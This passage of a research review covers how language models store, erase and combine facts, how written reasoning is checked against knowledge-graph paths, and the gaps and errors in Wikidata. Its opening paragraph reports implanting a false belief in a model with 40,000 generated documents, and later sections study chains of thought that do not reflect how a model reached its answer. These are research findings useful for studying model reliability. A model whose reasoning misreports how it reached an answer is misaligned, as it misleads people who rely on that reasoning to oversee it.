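More varied training text may also help when a model can write a longer answer. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 generated documents about a false claim, such as that people bake cakes at 450°F. The model then used this temperature when it wrote code for a smart oven, while facts added with AlphaEdit rarely carried over to such tasks. Claims that contradicted basic science remained fragile. These tests didn't require an immediate answer, so they don't contradict Shi's finding that extra exercises didn't help.

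### Whether an erased fact can still be inferred

Companies may need to remove a fact from a model because it is private or protected by copyright. A direct question can test whether the model still states the fact, but other facts may give it away. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, used YAGO3-10, a graph of over a million triples, to look for such facts. They erased 200 facts from each of two models and checked each one as follows:

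1. Start from the subject of the erased triple and collect nearby entities in the graph.
2. Ask the model whether each possible triple is true, with "Yes", "No" and "Unknown" as options.
3. Keep the triples that it affirms with enough confidence, and continue from their objects for up to three steps.
4. Give these triples to a judge model, which rates from 0 to 5 how well they support the erased fact.

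The effectiveness of the erasure is the average relative fall in this rating,

$$
U = \operatorname{average}\left(\frac{f_{\text{before}} - f_{\text{after}}}{f_{\text{before}}}\right),
$$

so 1 means that the judge can no longer infer any of the facts. One of the erasing methods, negative preference optimization (NPO), trains the model to make the original answers less likely. In one test with Qwen2.5-7B, it scored 0.389 when the judge saw only the model's confidence in the erased fact, and 0.244 when the judge saw the linked facts. In more than half of all the settings, the linked facts lowered the score by over 30%.

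How much this matters depends on what counts as an inference. In one case, the model no longer confidently affirmed that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto, but it still affirmed that the firm is known for Brookfield Office Properties and that this company owns Brookfield Place. The judge inferred the erased fact from these two triples, but they only make it plausible, because a company can own buildings by many architects. Wei and colleagues found that the judge's ratings on 50 cases correlated strongly with those of three PhD students, so people made similar inferences.

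In *GONE*, Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong (2026) used direct questions to erase Wikidata facts from Llama-3-8B, then tested the model with other kinds of questions as well. With the erasure method NPO, the forgetting score was 0.64 for direct questions, 0.41 for multi-hop questions and only 0.21 for questions in the reverse direction. Before the erasure, all three scores were about 0.1. The low score for reverse questions fits the reversal curse, since a model that learns the two directions of a fact separately can lose one and keep the other.

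One remedy is to erase supporting facts as well. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, illustrate this with Harry Potter. A model that no longer states that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings may still know that Arthur is the father of both. To block this path, it's enough to erase one of the two facts about Arthur. With many overlapping paths, the researchers looked for a minimum cut, the set of facts $C$ that breaks every path at the lowest total cost:

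$$
C^* = \arg\min_C \sum_{t \in C} u(t),
$$

where $u(t)$ is the model's confidence in fact $t$. This favours erasing facts that the model holds less firmly. They tested 100 facts per model with a version of NPO that also trains on facts to keep:

| Facts erased | Gemma 4 31B: paths weakened | Gemma 4 31B: nearby answers unchanged | Qwen3.5-27B: paths weakened | Qwen3.5-27B: nearby answers unchanged |
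|---|---|---|---|---|
| The target facts only | 0.39 | 93% | 0.56 | 95% |
| Targets and all supporting facts found | 1.00 | 20% | 0.95 | 61% |
| Targets and the minimum cut | 0.58 | 84% | 0.88 | 89% |

A score of 1.00 for weakened paths means every known path has lost at least one fact. Erasing all the supporting facts gave this score in Gemma but also changed most of its answers about nearby facts. The minimum cut was a compromise that left many of Gemma's paths usable.

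The method can only cut paths that it finds. Asking the models about related entities revealed paths for 76% of the targets in Gemma and 91% in Qwen. Adding entities decoded from hidden states raised these shares to 93% and 96%, so the models' replies alone had missed some paths to the erased facts.

### Evidence about original facts

Qwen2.5-7B failed on almost half of the two-hop questions about its original facts, so some of these facts may also have an unsuitable form. Shi tested this by using LEGIBLE to retrain the model on facts it already knew. The new two-hop questions led from these facts to second relations that had not appeared in the retraining, and the model could answer both single-fact questions. Its accuracy on these two-hop questions rose from 75% to 89%, while plain fine-tuning on the same sentences lowered it to 57%. The facts were the same before and after, so this comparison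 avoids the problem of unequal second facts. It suggests that the model can easily state some facts from its original training but has trouble using them as a first step.

Shi also looked for the bridge entity in 1,302 facts about who wrote a work. At the end of "[S] was written by", the logit lens ranked the author among the top ten tokens for 78% of the works. At the phrase describing the author in "The person who wrote [S] died in", it did so for at most 0.1% at any layer from 8 to 26. Replacing the model's state at that phrase with its state for the author's name raised accuracy on such questions from 27% to 39%. Since the model answered 27% correctly without this replacement, it must sometimes use either a form of the author's identity that the logit lens doesn't detect or a direct association between the work and the answer.

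These experiments can't show how a model stored a fact during its original training. LEGIBLE may create a representation that the model never had, and an edit can succeed at a layer where causal tracing finds little sign of the fact. Erasure results are also ambiguous. If a model stops stating that Ron and Ginny are siblings but still names Arthur as the father of both, it evidently doesn't derive the sibling fact automatically from the parent facts. The model may have relied on a separate association before the erasure, or the erasure may only have suppressed one answer.

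The improvement from LEGIBLE also seems limited to the facts that were rewritten. When Shi rewrote 120 facts of one relation, two-hop accuracy on the model's other facts of that relation rose only from 54% to 56%. The training therefore changed how the model represented particular facts but didn't teach it a better general way to combine them.

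## Checking written reasoning against paths in a graph

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called a chain of thought, is much easier to inspect than hidden states. If a model writes that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw and that Warsaw is in Poland, software can look for both triples in a graph and check that they connect. Reasoning that passes this check is grounded. It is causally faithful only if the written steps produced the answer, which can't be established from a graph alone.

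### Judging ready-made paths

*Direct Evaluation of Chain-of-Thought in Multi-hop Reasoning with Knowledge Graphs* (Nguyen, Luo and colleagues, 2024) checks the written reasoning of models from 2023, such as Llama 2 and the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT, against paths in a knowledge graph. One example question is "Who is Justin Bieber's brother?" A valid path in the graph is (Justin Bieber, child of, Jeremy Bieber), (Jeremy Bieber, father of, Jaxon Bieber).

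Their first experiment tested whether models recognise valid paths. Each prompt contained a question, its answer and a path, and the model had to say whether the path led to the answer. The researchers made three kinds of invalid path. They replaced entities at random, put the triples in the wrong order, or took a path that belonged to another question. The questions came from ComplexWebQuestions (CWQ), a set of multi-hop questions based on Freebase. The table shows how often three of the models judged each kind correctly without any solved examples:

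| Path | Llama 2 70B | Vicuna 33B | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 19% | 84% | 70% |
| Wrong entities | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Wrong order | 96% | 90% | 93% |
| From another question | 98% | 98% | 96% |
| Average | 78% | 93% | 90% |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude from the averages that the models have enough knowledge to reason. However, three of the four kinds of path are invalid, so a model that always answered "no" would average 75%. With solved examples in its prompt, Llama 2 accepted 93% of the valid paths but rejected only 32% to 59% of the invalid ones.

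Vicuna and ChatGPT did distinguish the paths, but this may not have required knowledge of the facts. A path from another question usually ends at the wrong entity, and a model can detect this by comparing the end of the path with the answer in the prompt.

### Turning written steps into a path

The second experiment checked reasoning that the models wrote themselves. It had five steps:

1. Show the model five solved examples with numbered reasoning steps, so that it uses the same format.
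2. For each step it writes, use a small language model to find the ten triples that are closest in meaning.
3. Score the ten triples again, taking into account whether the step names their entities, and keep the best one.
4. If the best score for any step is below 0.7, count a factual error.
5. Otherwise, check that each triple begins with the entity that ended the previous one, and that the path leads from an entity in the question to the correct answer.

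The score in the third step is

$$
\tilde{\tau} = \frac{\tau + \epsilon_h + \epsilon_t}{3},
$$

where $\tau$ is the similarity in meaning, and $\epsilon_h$ and $\epsilon_t$ measure how closely the triple's subject and object match names in the written step. A complete match counts as 1.

Suppose a model writes "Justin Bieber is the child of Jeremy Bieber" and the sentence's similarity to the first triple is 0.9 (an invented figure). Both names match completely, so the score is $(0.9 + 1 + 1)/3 \approx 0.97$. If "Jeremy Bieber is the father of Jaxon Bieber" gets the same score, both steps pass. The second triple begins with Jeremy Bieber, where the first one ended, and the path runs from Justin to Jaxon, so the reasoning is valid.

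The formula gives the relation little weight. When both names match, the score reaches 0.7 even if $\tau$ is only 0.1. A model could write that Jeremy Bieber is Jaxon's employer and probably still pass.

### Right answers with invalid steps

Nguyen and colleagues applied this check to 1,421 questions from CWQ and 1,813 from GrailQA, another set based on Freebase. The F1 scores below are out of 100 and count refusals and badly formatted replies as missing. ChatGPT is listed last because the researchers assumed it had 175 billion parameters, which OpenAI has not confirmed.

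| Model | CWQ: answers | CWQ: reasoning | CWQ: gap | GrailQA: answers | GrailQA: reasoning | GrailQA: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 36.5 | 25.2 | 11.3 | 16.4 | 2.1 | 14.2 |
| Qwen 7B | 32.5 | 19.4 | 13.1 | 13.4 | 1.6 | 11.7 |
| Qwen 14B | 40.4 | 27.4 | 13.0 | 18.8 | 2.1 | 16.7 |
| Vicuna 33B | 44.5 | 15.9 | 28.6 | 18.3 | 1.0 | 17.3 |
| Llama 2 70B | 49.8 | 34.0 | 15.8 | 22.1 | 2.9 | 19.2 |
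| ChatGPT | 49.9 | 37.1 | 12.7 | 23.7 | 4.2 | 19.5 |

Every model gave more correct answers than valid chains of reasoning. The researchers report that the gap widens as models get larger, and suggest that large models may know the final answer without having to reason. On GrailQA the gap grows with size, apart from the two smallest models. On CWQ there is no steady trend, and ChatGPT's gap is smaller than Qwen 7B's.

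If the same share of correct answers had invalid steps in every model, a model with more correct answers would have a larger gap between its answer and reasoning scores. So even the GrailQA trend doesn't mean that larger models reason less soundly. Dividing the reasoning score by the answer score corrects for this, and on GrailQA gives 13% for Mistral 7B and 18% for ChatGPT. By this measure, the larger model did slightly better.

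### Faults in the model and faults in the check

A step marked "invalid" may still be true. Freebase lacks many facts, and Nguyen and colleagues kept only the parts of it that the benchmarks' own database queries returned. If a model correctly stated a fact outside those parts, the software had to match it to some other triple and would often report a factual error. Factual errors were the most common kind of error in the results.

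Checking against the reduced graph also penalises valid paths that the graph leaves out. A model could reason that Justin and Jaxon Bieber are half-brothers because both are sons of Jeremy, or it could recall directly that they are brothers. If the graph contains only the path through Jeremy, the direct statement fails the check. Models that know more facts can take more of these missing paths, so this flaw in the check could widen the gap for larger models.

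The matching can go wrong even when the graph has the relevant fact. In one of the paper's examples, a model wrote that Helen Keller died in Connecticut. The closest triple gave Easton, a town in Connecticut, but the match scored only 0.57, so the software counted a true step as a factual error. In another example, the software matched "Rihanna was raised in Barbados" to a triple about Rihanna's nationality and accepted the step, although nationality doesn't show where someone grew up.

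To measure such errors, two PhD students marked 100 of ChatGPT's replies to CWQ questions. They judged 95% of the chains that the software accepted to be valid, but the software accepted only 84% of the chains they judged valid. As a rough correction, applying these rates to all of ChatGPT's CWQ replies raises the share with valid reasoning from 36% to about 41%. Since 48% of the replies had correct answers, the gap shrinks from 12 percentage points to about 7.

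This correction doesn't cover alternative paths, because the students marked a step as wrong if its entities or relation were not in the benchmark's own paths. Nobody made a similar comparison for GrailQA, where the reasoning scores of 1 to 4 are so low that matching problems may explain much of the result.

Some of the invalid chains have real gaps. When asked for the currency of the country that once used the Brazilian cruzado, a model wrote two steps that both repeated that Brazil had used the cruzado. It then correctly answered "Brazilian real", but never wrote that Brazil now uses the real. This is good evidence that a correct answer can follow an incomplete explanation.

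### Checks on newer models

Reasoning models, which receive extra training to work through problems at length, write text that is harder to match to a single path. *LCoT-GV* (2026) notes that they may repeat a step hundreds or thousands of times. Its method splits the text at words such as "So" and "Wait", and links steps that support or contradict each other. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) also represents reasoning as a graph of steps, because a line of thought can branch and later merge. These graphs show only how the steps relate to each other, so a consistent chain of false statements could look sound unless the facts are checked against an outside source.

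*Assessing LLM Reasoning Steps via Principal Knowledge Grounding* (Hwang, Cho and colleagues, 2025) compares reasoning with a large collection of single facts instead of a path. It measures separately whether a model recalls the facts a question requires and whether it applies them properly, while a path check gives one verdict for both. *Co-Evolving Structured Knowledge and Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction for models that look up triples. A judge model grades separately whether the answer is based on the triples and whether the reasoning is logically correct.

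*Omanic* locates errors by asking about each step separately. Gu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Omanic*, extended existing two-hop questions with Wikidata triples, and experts checked the resulting 967 four-hop questions. One of them breaks down like this:

1. Who is the author of *Candida*? (Bernard Shaw)
2. What is Shaw's country of citizenship? (Ireland)
3. How many different committees of three can a group of seven people form? (35)
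4. Which Irish political party was founded 35 years before 1968? (Fine Gael)

The full question combines all four, and the model chooses from four possible answers. The researchers also asked each smaller question on its own, supplying the correct answers to the earlier ones where necessary:

| Question | GPT-5.4, direct answer | GPT-5.4, written steps | Claude Sonnet 4.6, direct answer | Claude Sonnet 4.6, written steps |
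|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full question | 49% | 71% | 55% | 73% |
| Step 1 | 86% | 94% | 91% | 94% |
| Step 2 | 87% | 96% | 88% | 96% |
| Step 3 | 85% | 93% | 87% | 93% |
| Step 4 | 66% | 80% | 68% | 80% |

Step 4 was the hardest even when the models had the correct earlier answers, with 28.3% of direct answers to it wrong across the tested models. The error rate rose to 33.0% when each model had to use its own earlier answers, so inherited mistakes account for only a small part of the difficulty.

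Writing out its reasoning helped a model most when it knew all the facts. If it had answered all four smaller questions correctly, its accuracy on the full question rose by 21.9 percentage points, from about 60%. It gained nothing when it had answered three of them incorrectly. Gu and colleagues call this a knowledge floor.

*Omanic* therefore shows what recent models can do at each step more reliably than the Freebase check does. But it doesn't grade the reasoning a model writes for the full question. A model could answer all four smaller questions correctly and still give an unsound explanation when asked the full question.

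*Hop, Skip, and Overthink* (2025) used human annotators to mark errors in six models' own reasoning chains on three multi-hop datasets. Manual marking avoids the problems of automatic matching but takes far more work.

### Making a model follow the graph

A system can make the model use paths from the graph instead of checking its reasoning afterwards. In Reasoning on Graphs (RoG), the model first plans a sequence of relations. *HiddenPathQA* (2026) explains that software then searches the graph for paths whose relation names resemble those in the plan. To find Justin Bieber's brother, the model might plan "child of", then "father of". The software follows these relations from Justin Bieber and gives the resulting path to the model, which uses it to answer.

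The model can still misreport or ignore the path. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Graph-constrained Reasoning*, cite an analysis that put RoG's hallucination errors at 33%. Their own method prevents the model from writing a path that isn't in the graph:

1. Software collects every path of up to two links from the entities in the question and splits the paths into tokens.
2. A small model, trained for this task, writes a path one token at a time. At each point, it can choose only tokens that continue one of the collected paths.
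3. When the path is complete, the restriction ends and the model proposes an answer.
4. The small model produces ten such paths with proposed answers at the same time, in a single call. A larger model, such as GPT-4o-mini, reads them and gives the final answer.

In the second step, the system multiplies the model's probability for each token $w_i$ by a factor that is either 1 or 0:

$$
P(w_i \mid q, w_{<i}) \cdot C(w_i \mid w_{<i}).
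$$

Here $q$ is the question, $w_{<i}$ are the tokens already written, and $C$ is 1 if the tokens up to and including $w_i$ are the start of a collected path. For example, after "Justin Bieber, child of", the model can continue only with the name of one of his parents in the graph.

Luo and colleagues report that 100% of the correct answers had paths found in the graph, which follows from the design, since the model can't write any others. Without this restriction, accuracy on CWQ hardly changed, but only 48.1% of the correct answers had paths in the graph. In one case, the unrestricted model wrote that the American football player JaMarcus Russell was born in Tampa and then correctly answered that he is from Mobile, Alabama, so the path can't have been the reason for that answer.

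The restriction ensures that a path exists in the graph, but not that it supports the answer. When asked who Niall Ferguson's wife is, the restricted model wrote a path from Ferguson to his son and from the son to his other parent, Ayaan Hirsi Ali. Both triples were in the graph and the answer was correct, but the path doesn't establish that the two are married, since unmarried people can also have a child together.

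### Whether the displayed path explains the answer

Developers often present such paths as explanations. In *DTKG*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) say their system's answers rely strictly on the triples in the selected paths, "thus ensuring the interpretability". But a language model generates the final answer from those paths, and the two performance measures they describe assess only whether that answer is correct. In graph-constrained reasoning, too, the larger model can use its own knowledge when it reads the ten paths.

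In *Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) try to measure how much an answer depends on the graph. One of their questions is which American directors have worked with winners of the Best Actor Oscar. Their system, CCoR, chooses relations that lead from the award to its winners and then to directors. It then follows another relation to find each director's nationality. Earlier systems often rely on the model's memory for this last step, so they might count the British director Tom Hooper as American.

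The knowledge grounded rate (KGR) gives each answer a weight $w$ based on its source:

| Source of the final answer | Weight |
|---|---|
| A query run on the graph | 1 |
| Candidates from the graph, from which the model chose using its own knowledge | 0.5 |
| The model's own knowledge alone | 0 |

The rate is the average weight over $N$ questions, and Faithful-F1 multiplies it by the accuracy of the answers:

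$$
\text{KGR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w(a_i), \qquad \text{Faithful-F1} = \text{KGR} \times F_1,
$$

where $a_i$ is the source of answer $i$. These are the results on CWQ with GPT-4.1-mini:

| System | F1 | KGR | Faithful-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written steps without a graph | 35.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Think-on-Graph | 41.2 | 30.3 | 12.5 |
| Plan-on-Graph | 42.2 | 37.1 | 15.7 |
| CCoR | 57.8 | 69.1 | 39.9 |

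When CCoR gets full weight, the relations explain where the answer came from, because the answer is the result of running them as a query. They don't explain why the language model chose those relations. They also don't reveal anything about the model's parametric knowledge, since the facts came from the graph.

A high KGR also doesn't mean that the grounded answers are correct, and multiplying by F1 doesn't fix this. Suppose a system takes half its answers from the graph and half from memory, and half of all its answers are correct. Its Faithful-F1 is 25% whether the correct answers all came from the graph or all came from memory. Averaging $w(a_i)$ times the accuracy of each answer would distinguish the two cases.

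KGR depends on a record of where each answer came from. A stronger test is to change the path and see how the answer changes. Canedo (2026) did this in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, using 125 questions and six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each prompt contained 50 Wikidata triples, including the path to the answer. Replacing all the triples outside the path with unrelated ones changed the average F1 score by only 0.003. Replacing the whole set with triples for another question lowered the score from 0.627 to 0.231, even though the models were allowed to use their own knowledge.

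The answers that stayed correct after the swap came almost entirely from the models' memory. With the wrong triples, the score was 0.551 on questions that the models could already answer without a graph and 0.006 on the others. So if a model already knows an answer, a correct path in its prompt is weak evidence that it used the path. Canedo acknowledges that the swap removes the right evidence and adds irrelevant evidence at the same time, so it can't separate the two effects.

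Canedo also scored the triples that models cited as evidence. As the share of unrelated triples grew, the share of citations that matched a supplied triple fell from 91% to 89%, but the answers stayed just as accurate.

### Grounded reasoning and causal faithfulness

Both Nguyen and colleagues and Luo and colleagues call reasoning "faithful" when it matches the graph. Other researchers use the word for reasoning that reflects how the model reached its answer. Reasoning can have either property without the other, as two invented cases show:

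| | Grounded but not causally faithful | Causally faithful but not grounded |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Which country is Marie Curie's birthplace in? | Which province is Canada's capital in? |
| Written steps | She was born in Warsaw. Warsaw is in Poland. | Canada's capital is Toronto. Toronto is in Ontario. |
| Answer | Poland | Ontario |
| Change to the first step | Warsaw becomes Paris | Toronto becomes Montreal |
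| Answer after the change | Poland | Quebec |

Both answers are correct. In the first case, every step matches the graph, but the model went straight from Curie to Poland without using the steps. In the second, the first step is false because Canada's capital is Ottawa, but the model relied on it and got the right answer only because Toronto and Ottawa are in the same province. A path check would accept the first explanation and reject the second, although only the second shows how the model reached its answer.

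Real reasoning varies in a similar way. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FAITHCOT-BENCH*, had two experts label 1,183 chains of thought from four models:

| | Labelled faithful | Labelled unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 605 | 185 |
| Wrong answer | 189 | 204 |

The experts judged the reasoning unfaithful for about 23% of the correct answers and faithful for almost half of the wrong ones. They looked for signs in the text, such as skipped steps or an explanation that seemed to justify an answer chosen in advance. Because they couldn't observe the models' computations, their labels are informed guesses about whether the written reasoning produced the answer.

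Testing whether a model relies on its written reasoning requires an intervention. Researchers can insert a mistake into a step, delete steps, or stop the model early and ask for its answer. If the answer never changes, the model probably didn't need those steps. Shen and colleagues compared such tests with the experts' labels. For Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics problems, inserting mistakes identified unfaithful reasoning with an F1 score of 66.7, compared with 37.4 for random guessing. For Qwen2.5-7B on TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions, the scores were 38.5 and 34.8. The researchers explain that each step in a calculation usually depends on the one before, while factual reasoning often contains steps that the answer doesn't depend on.

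However, an intervention can work even if its results agree poorly with the experts' labels. If a model writes a clear, complete explanation that it never uses, the experts may well label it faithful, and an intervention that correctly shows that the explanation was not used would be marked wrong.

An intervention can still be misleading. When a researcher changes Warsaw to Paris, the model may correct the mistake and answer "Poland", even if it normally relies on the written step. A model may also change its answer because the text has stopped making sense. To reduce that risk, *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses changes that break the causal chain but keep the text coherent. A knowledge graph can supply replacements of the right type, along with the answer each one should produce. If changing Warsaw to Paris changes the answer to France,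 that is better evidence that the model relies on the written step than a change to some other answer.

Researchers can also intervene inside the model. In *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026), researchers showed the Canadian flag to a model that processes images and text, and asked it to name the administrative division that contains the country's capital. It answered "Ottawa, Ontario". When they changed the internal components related to the country, it answered "Athens, Attica", even though the flag and question stayed the same. In a test with 40 multi-hop cases, changing the country concept could also redirect the final answer. This is evidence that the model uses an internal representation of the country, but not that it would use a written sentence naming the country.

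Researchers could use the same kind of swap to test whether an answer depends on a written step. They would let the model write "She was born in Warsaw" and then replace the hidden states for Warsaw with those for Paris, in one run at the written word and in another wherever the model represents Warsaw while reading the question. If only the first replacement changes the answer to France, the answer depends on the written step. If only the second does, the model worked out the birthplace before it wrote anything and did not rely on the sentence to answer.

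## Errors and gaps in the reference graph

The path checks against Freebase rejected some true steps because the graph lacked them. Any test that uses a graph as its answer key can mark a correct answer wrong for the same reason. This can also happen when a triple in the graph is wrong or out of date, or when the software fails to recognise that the model's answer and the graph's answer mean the same thing.

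### Missing is not false

Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues (2023), in *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases*, use a small graph about Marie Curie as an example. It lists Poland as her only citizenship, although she also held Russian and French citizenship. A model that calls her a French citizen is right, but the verdict depends on how the software treats missing triples:

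| Assumption | Treatment of a missing triple | "Curie was a French citizen" (true) | "Curie was an Australian citizen" (false) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-world | False | False | False |
| Open-world | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Partial completeness | False if the graph has another object for the same subject and relation, otherwise unknown | False | False |

None of these rules gets both statements right. The open-world assumption is the most cautious, but under it the software can never mark a statement false just because the statement is missing from the graph. Most graphs also have no way to record a negative fact, such as that Stephen Hawking did not win a Nobel Prize.

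Treating missing triples as false can distort a score badly. Suppose a model makes 100 statements, of which 80 are true, and the graph contains 60% of the true ones and none of the false ones. The software finds 48 matches. If it counts everything else as wrong, it reports a precision of 48%, and 32 true statements become errors. In general,

$$
P_{\text{reported}} = P_{\text{actual}} \times c = 0.80 \times 0.60 = 0.48,
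$$

where $c$ is the share of the model's true statements that the graph contains. Dividing the reported precision by $c$ would correct the score, but $c$ depends on what the model talks about. If only 70 of another model's 100 statements are true, but they concern famous people and the graph contains 80% of them, that model scores 56% and beats the more accurate one. Yang, Lin and Zhang (2022), in *Rethinking Knowledge Graph Evaluation Under the Open-World Assumption*, describe the same problem for programs that predict missing triples, where a stronger program can get a lower score.

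*Inferring Missing Entity Type Instances for Knowledge Base Completion* (2015) measured the effect in an early test with Freebase. A program's top 100 predictions about entity types scored 87.7 out of 100 when marked automatically against the graph and 97.3 when marked by hand.

Missing triples affect factual probes less than extracted graphs, because each probe starts from a triple in the reference graph, while the model chooses the topics of an extracted graph. *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues, 2025), another version of their study of the GPT-4.1 graph, found only 43% of the sampled entities in Wikidata, which therefore can't confirm or contradict claims about the rest.

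### How complete Wikidata is

Completeness varies so much between relations that a single figure would mean little. *Linking Speakers of the German Parliament to Wikidata* (2026) examined the entries of 4,325 parliamentary speakers, a prominent group. About 98% to 100% had basic details such as gender, date of birth and party, but only about 24% had a place of education. *Gender Gap Through Time and Space* (2015) covered all 2.6 million people then in Wikidata and found that 58% had a date of birth, 41% a citizenship and 24% a place of birth. Among those with a recorded gender, 15.6% were women.

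Those figures are old, but large gaps remained in 2023. *Evaluating the Knowledge Base Completion Potential of GPT* (Veseli, Razniewski and colleagues, 2023) counted 4.2 million citizenship statements and 4.6 million subjects that should have had one but didn't. For native languages, it counted about 265,000 statements and 7.9 million subjects missing one.

*Filling in the Blanks?* (2025), a review of research on Wikidata's gaps, reports that even entries of the same class differ greatly in how much detail they contain. It also describes a bias towards recent events and people, though birth dates suggest that this bias is stronger in other graphs based on Wikipedia. Saeed and Razniewski note that Wikipedia, an important source for these graphs, has a documented Western skew and covers the Global South thinly.

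Random gaps in the graph would lower every model's score by a similar proportion. If the gaps are more common for some groups of people, a model can appear to know less about those groups only because the graph has fewer answers to match. *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata* (2026) uses 200,000 randomly chosen people to test whether missing details are related to gender, citizenship, birth before or after 1900, and the number of linked Wikipedia pages.

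### When people judge the missing statements

Two studies had people check language models' predictions of facts missing from Wikidata. *Evaluating Language Models for Knowledge Base Completion* (Veseli, Singhania and colleagues, 2023) used BERT to fill in missing objects for seven relations. It kept only predictions above a confidence threshold, set using facts that Wikidata did contain. Paid annotators then searched the web and rated 50 predictions per relation. The later study did the same with GPT-3 for 800 predictions across 16 relations.

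| Relation | Subjects without it in Wikidata | BERT: judged correct | GPT-3: judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizenship | 4.6 million | 90% | 82% |
| Native language | 7.9 million | 82% | 82% |
| Continent | 889,000 | – | 88% |
| Owner | 416,000 | – | 24% |
| Language of a film | 71,000 | 76% | 82% |
| Manufacturer | 31,000 | 22% | – |
| Developer | 29,000 | 62% | 94% |
| Capital | 973 | – | 14% |

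A test that treated missing triples as false would have marked all of these predictions incorrect. Assuming that they are generally true would be just as wrong, because Wikidata lists most capitals, and the few entities without a listed capital are probably unusual cases, some of which may not have one.

Veseli and colleagues estimate that GPT-3 could add 27 million statements to Wikidata with 90% accuracy. The 90% is an average that gives more weight to relations with many missing statements, and two-thirds of the 27 million statements concern the language a work is written in. The simple average over the 16 relations is 74%.

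The annotators' "correct" ratings also include statements that they found only plausible. They found evidence for 52% of BERT's citizenship predictions and judged another 38% plausible. Both the model and the annotator may have guessed from the person's name, so a high rating doesn't show that the model had learned the fact. Only 8% of the subjects in the citizenship sample had an English Wikipedia article, so BERT's training text probably contained nothing about most of them.

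### Wrong and outdated triples

*A Study of the Quality of Wikidata* (Shenoy, Ilievski and colleagues, 2021) looked for signs of low quality across the whole graph, which then had about 1.15 billion statements. Editors had merged more than 2 million duplicate entries, and nobody knew how many remained. The study also checked statements against the editors' own rules, for example that an occupation must belong to a person or a similar entity. Under rules of ordinary strictness, 0.76% of statements had a subject of the wrong type. For relations that should hold in both directions, 1.25% of statements lacked the reverse, compared with 84% of the spouse triples in the GPT-4.1 graph.

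Such checks detect only some errors. Giving the wrong city as a person's birthplace, for example, breaks no rule about types. Sometimes the rule itself is wrong. The relation "towards" was meant for transport stops, but editors also used it for the direction of blood flow in veins, so all 64 of its uses broke the rule.

Li checked the facts themselves while repairing the benchmark of rare facts. Web searches confirmed Wikidata's answers about obscure entities at very different rates:

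| Relation | Confirmed |
|---|---|
| Body of water that a river flows into | 100% |
| Founding year | about 95% |
| Founder | 75% |
| Sculptor | about 70% |
| Screenwriter | 50% |
| Headquarters | 25% |

The percentages are rough because Li made only about 120 checks. Many headquarters entries were out of date. Wikidata still placed the streaming company Roku in Los Gatos, although it had moved to San Jose in 2019. For sculptures, the listed "creator" was often the foundry that cast the bronze.

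These errors had made some models look worse than they were, because their correct answers were marked wrong. After Li corrected the wrong answers in the benchmark, the affected questions dropped from tier 7, which no landmark model could answer, to tier 5.

Updates are usually faster than in Roku's case. *Open Domain Knowledge Extraction for Knowledge Graphs* (2023) compared Wikidata with Wikipedia on facts people had asked a virtual assistant about, and found that Wikidata was 69 days behind on average. The lag was 85 days for facts people had flagged on social media. Heights, populations, net worths and partners were among the details most often out of date. The questions reflected users' interests, so less popular entities may go much longer without updates.

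### Matching an answer to the graph

An ambiguous question can lead to wrong marks even when the graph is correct and complete. Of the 119 changes Li made to the benchmark after the audit, 64 made a question more specific and only four corrected a fact. "In what year was Putnam founded?" could refer to a town in Connecticut or to one of several other places, and dozens of painters produced a "Madonna and Child". Wikidata's codes distinguish these entities, but software loses the distinction when it replaces a code with a name.

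The relation can also be ambiguous. Li's software had stored 1905 as the founding year of the George Eastman Museum, but that is the year the building was constructed. Wikidata correctly gives 1947 as the museum's founding year.

Some questions have several correct answers. The Cinémathèque de Tanger has three founders, so a model that names one may be marked wrong if the answer key lists only another. Including every object from the graph in the answer key solves this only if the graph's list is complete.

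Veseli and colleagues describe two further mismatches in BERT's answers. It often named a country when the graph had a city, and "French" when the graph had "France". A list of aliases may not cover the second case, because a nationality isn't another name for a country. The researchers wrote a dictionary linking nationalities to countries, but it barely helped. BERT could answer only 1% of citizenship questions while keeping 90% of its answers correct, compared with 23% after further training, so poor matching was not the main reason for its low score.

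If the graph lists Warsaw as Marie Curie's birthplace and a model outputs "Poland", software could follow the graph's path from Warsaw to Poland to recognize that the answer is correct but less precise. The test designer still has to decide how much credit the answer deserves, since "Europe" would pass the same check.

### What a triple leaves out

A plain triple has no place for a date. (Elizabeth II, position held, Head of the Commonwealth) was true for 70 years and is now false. Wikidata therefore lets editors attach qualifiers, extra pairs of properties and values, so that a statement becomes

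$$
(s, r, o, Q), \qquad Q = \{(\text{start time}, \text{6 February 1952}),\ (\text{end time}, \text{8 September 2022})\}.
$$

Software could use such dates on (Warsaw, country, Poland) to tell that the triple doesn't apply to the year of Marie Curie's birth. But many test sets discard the qualifiers. *WikiFactDiff* (2024), a dataset of changed facts, uses the dates to select triples but includes only the triples themselves.

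Editors can also give each statement a rank. They kept the statement that Pluto is a planet but marked it deprecated, so a test that ignores ranks may count an outdated answer as correct. Shenoy and colleagues found 10 million deprecated statements, most of them about astronomy.

Disputed claims are harder to handle. Wikidata can store rival claims with their sources, but Li found entries that gave only one claim. For example, Wikidata listed Loaita Cay, an islet in the South China Sea, under Vietnam, although China and the Philippines also claim it. A model that explains the dispute gives a better answer than the triple does, but simply matching its answer against the triple may mark it wrong.

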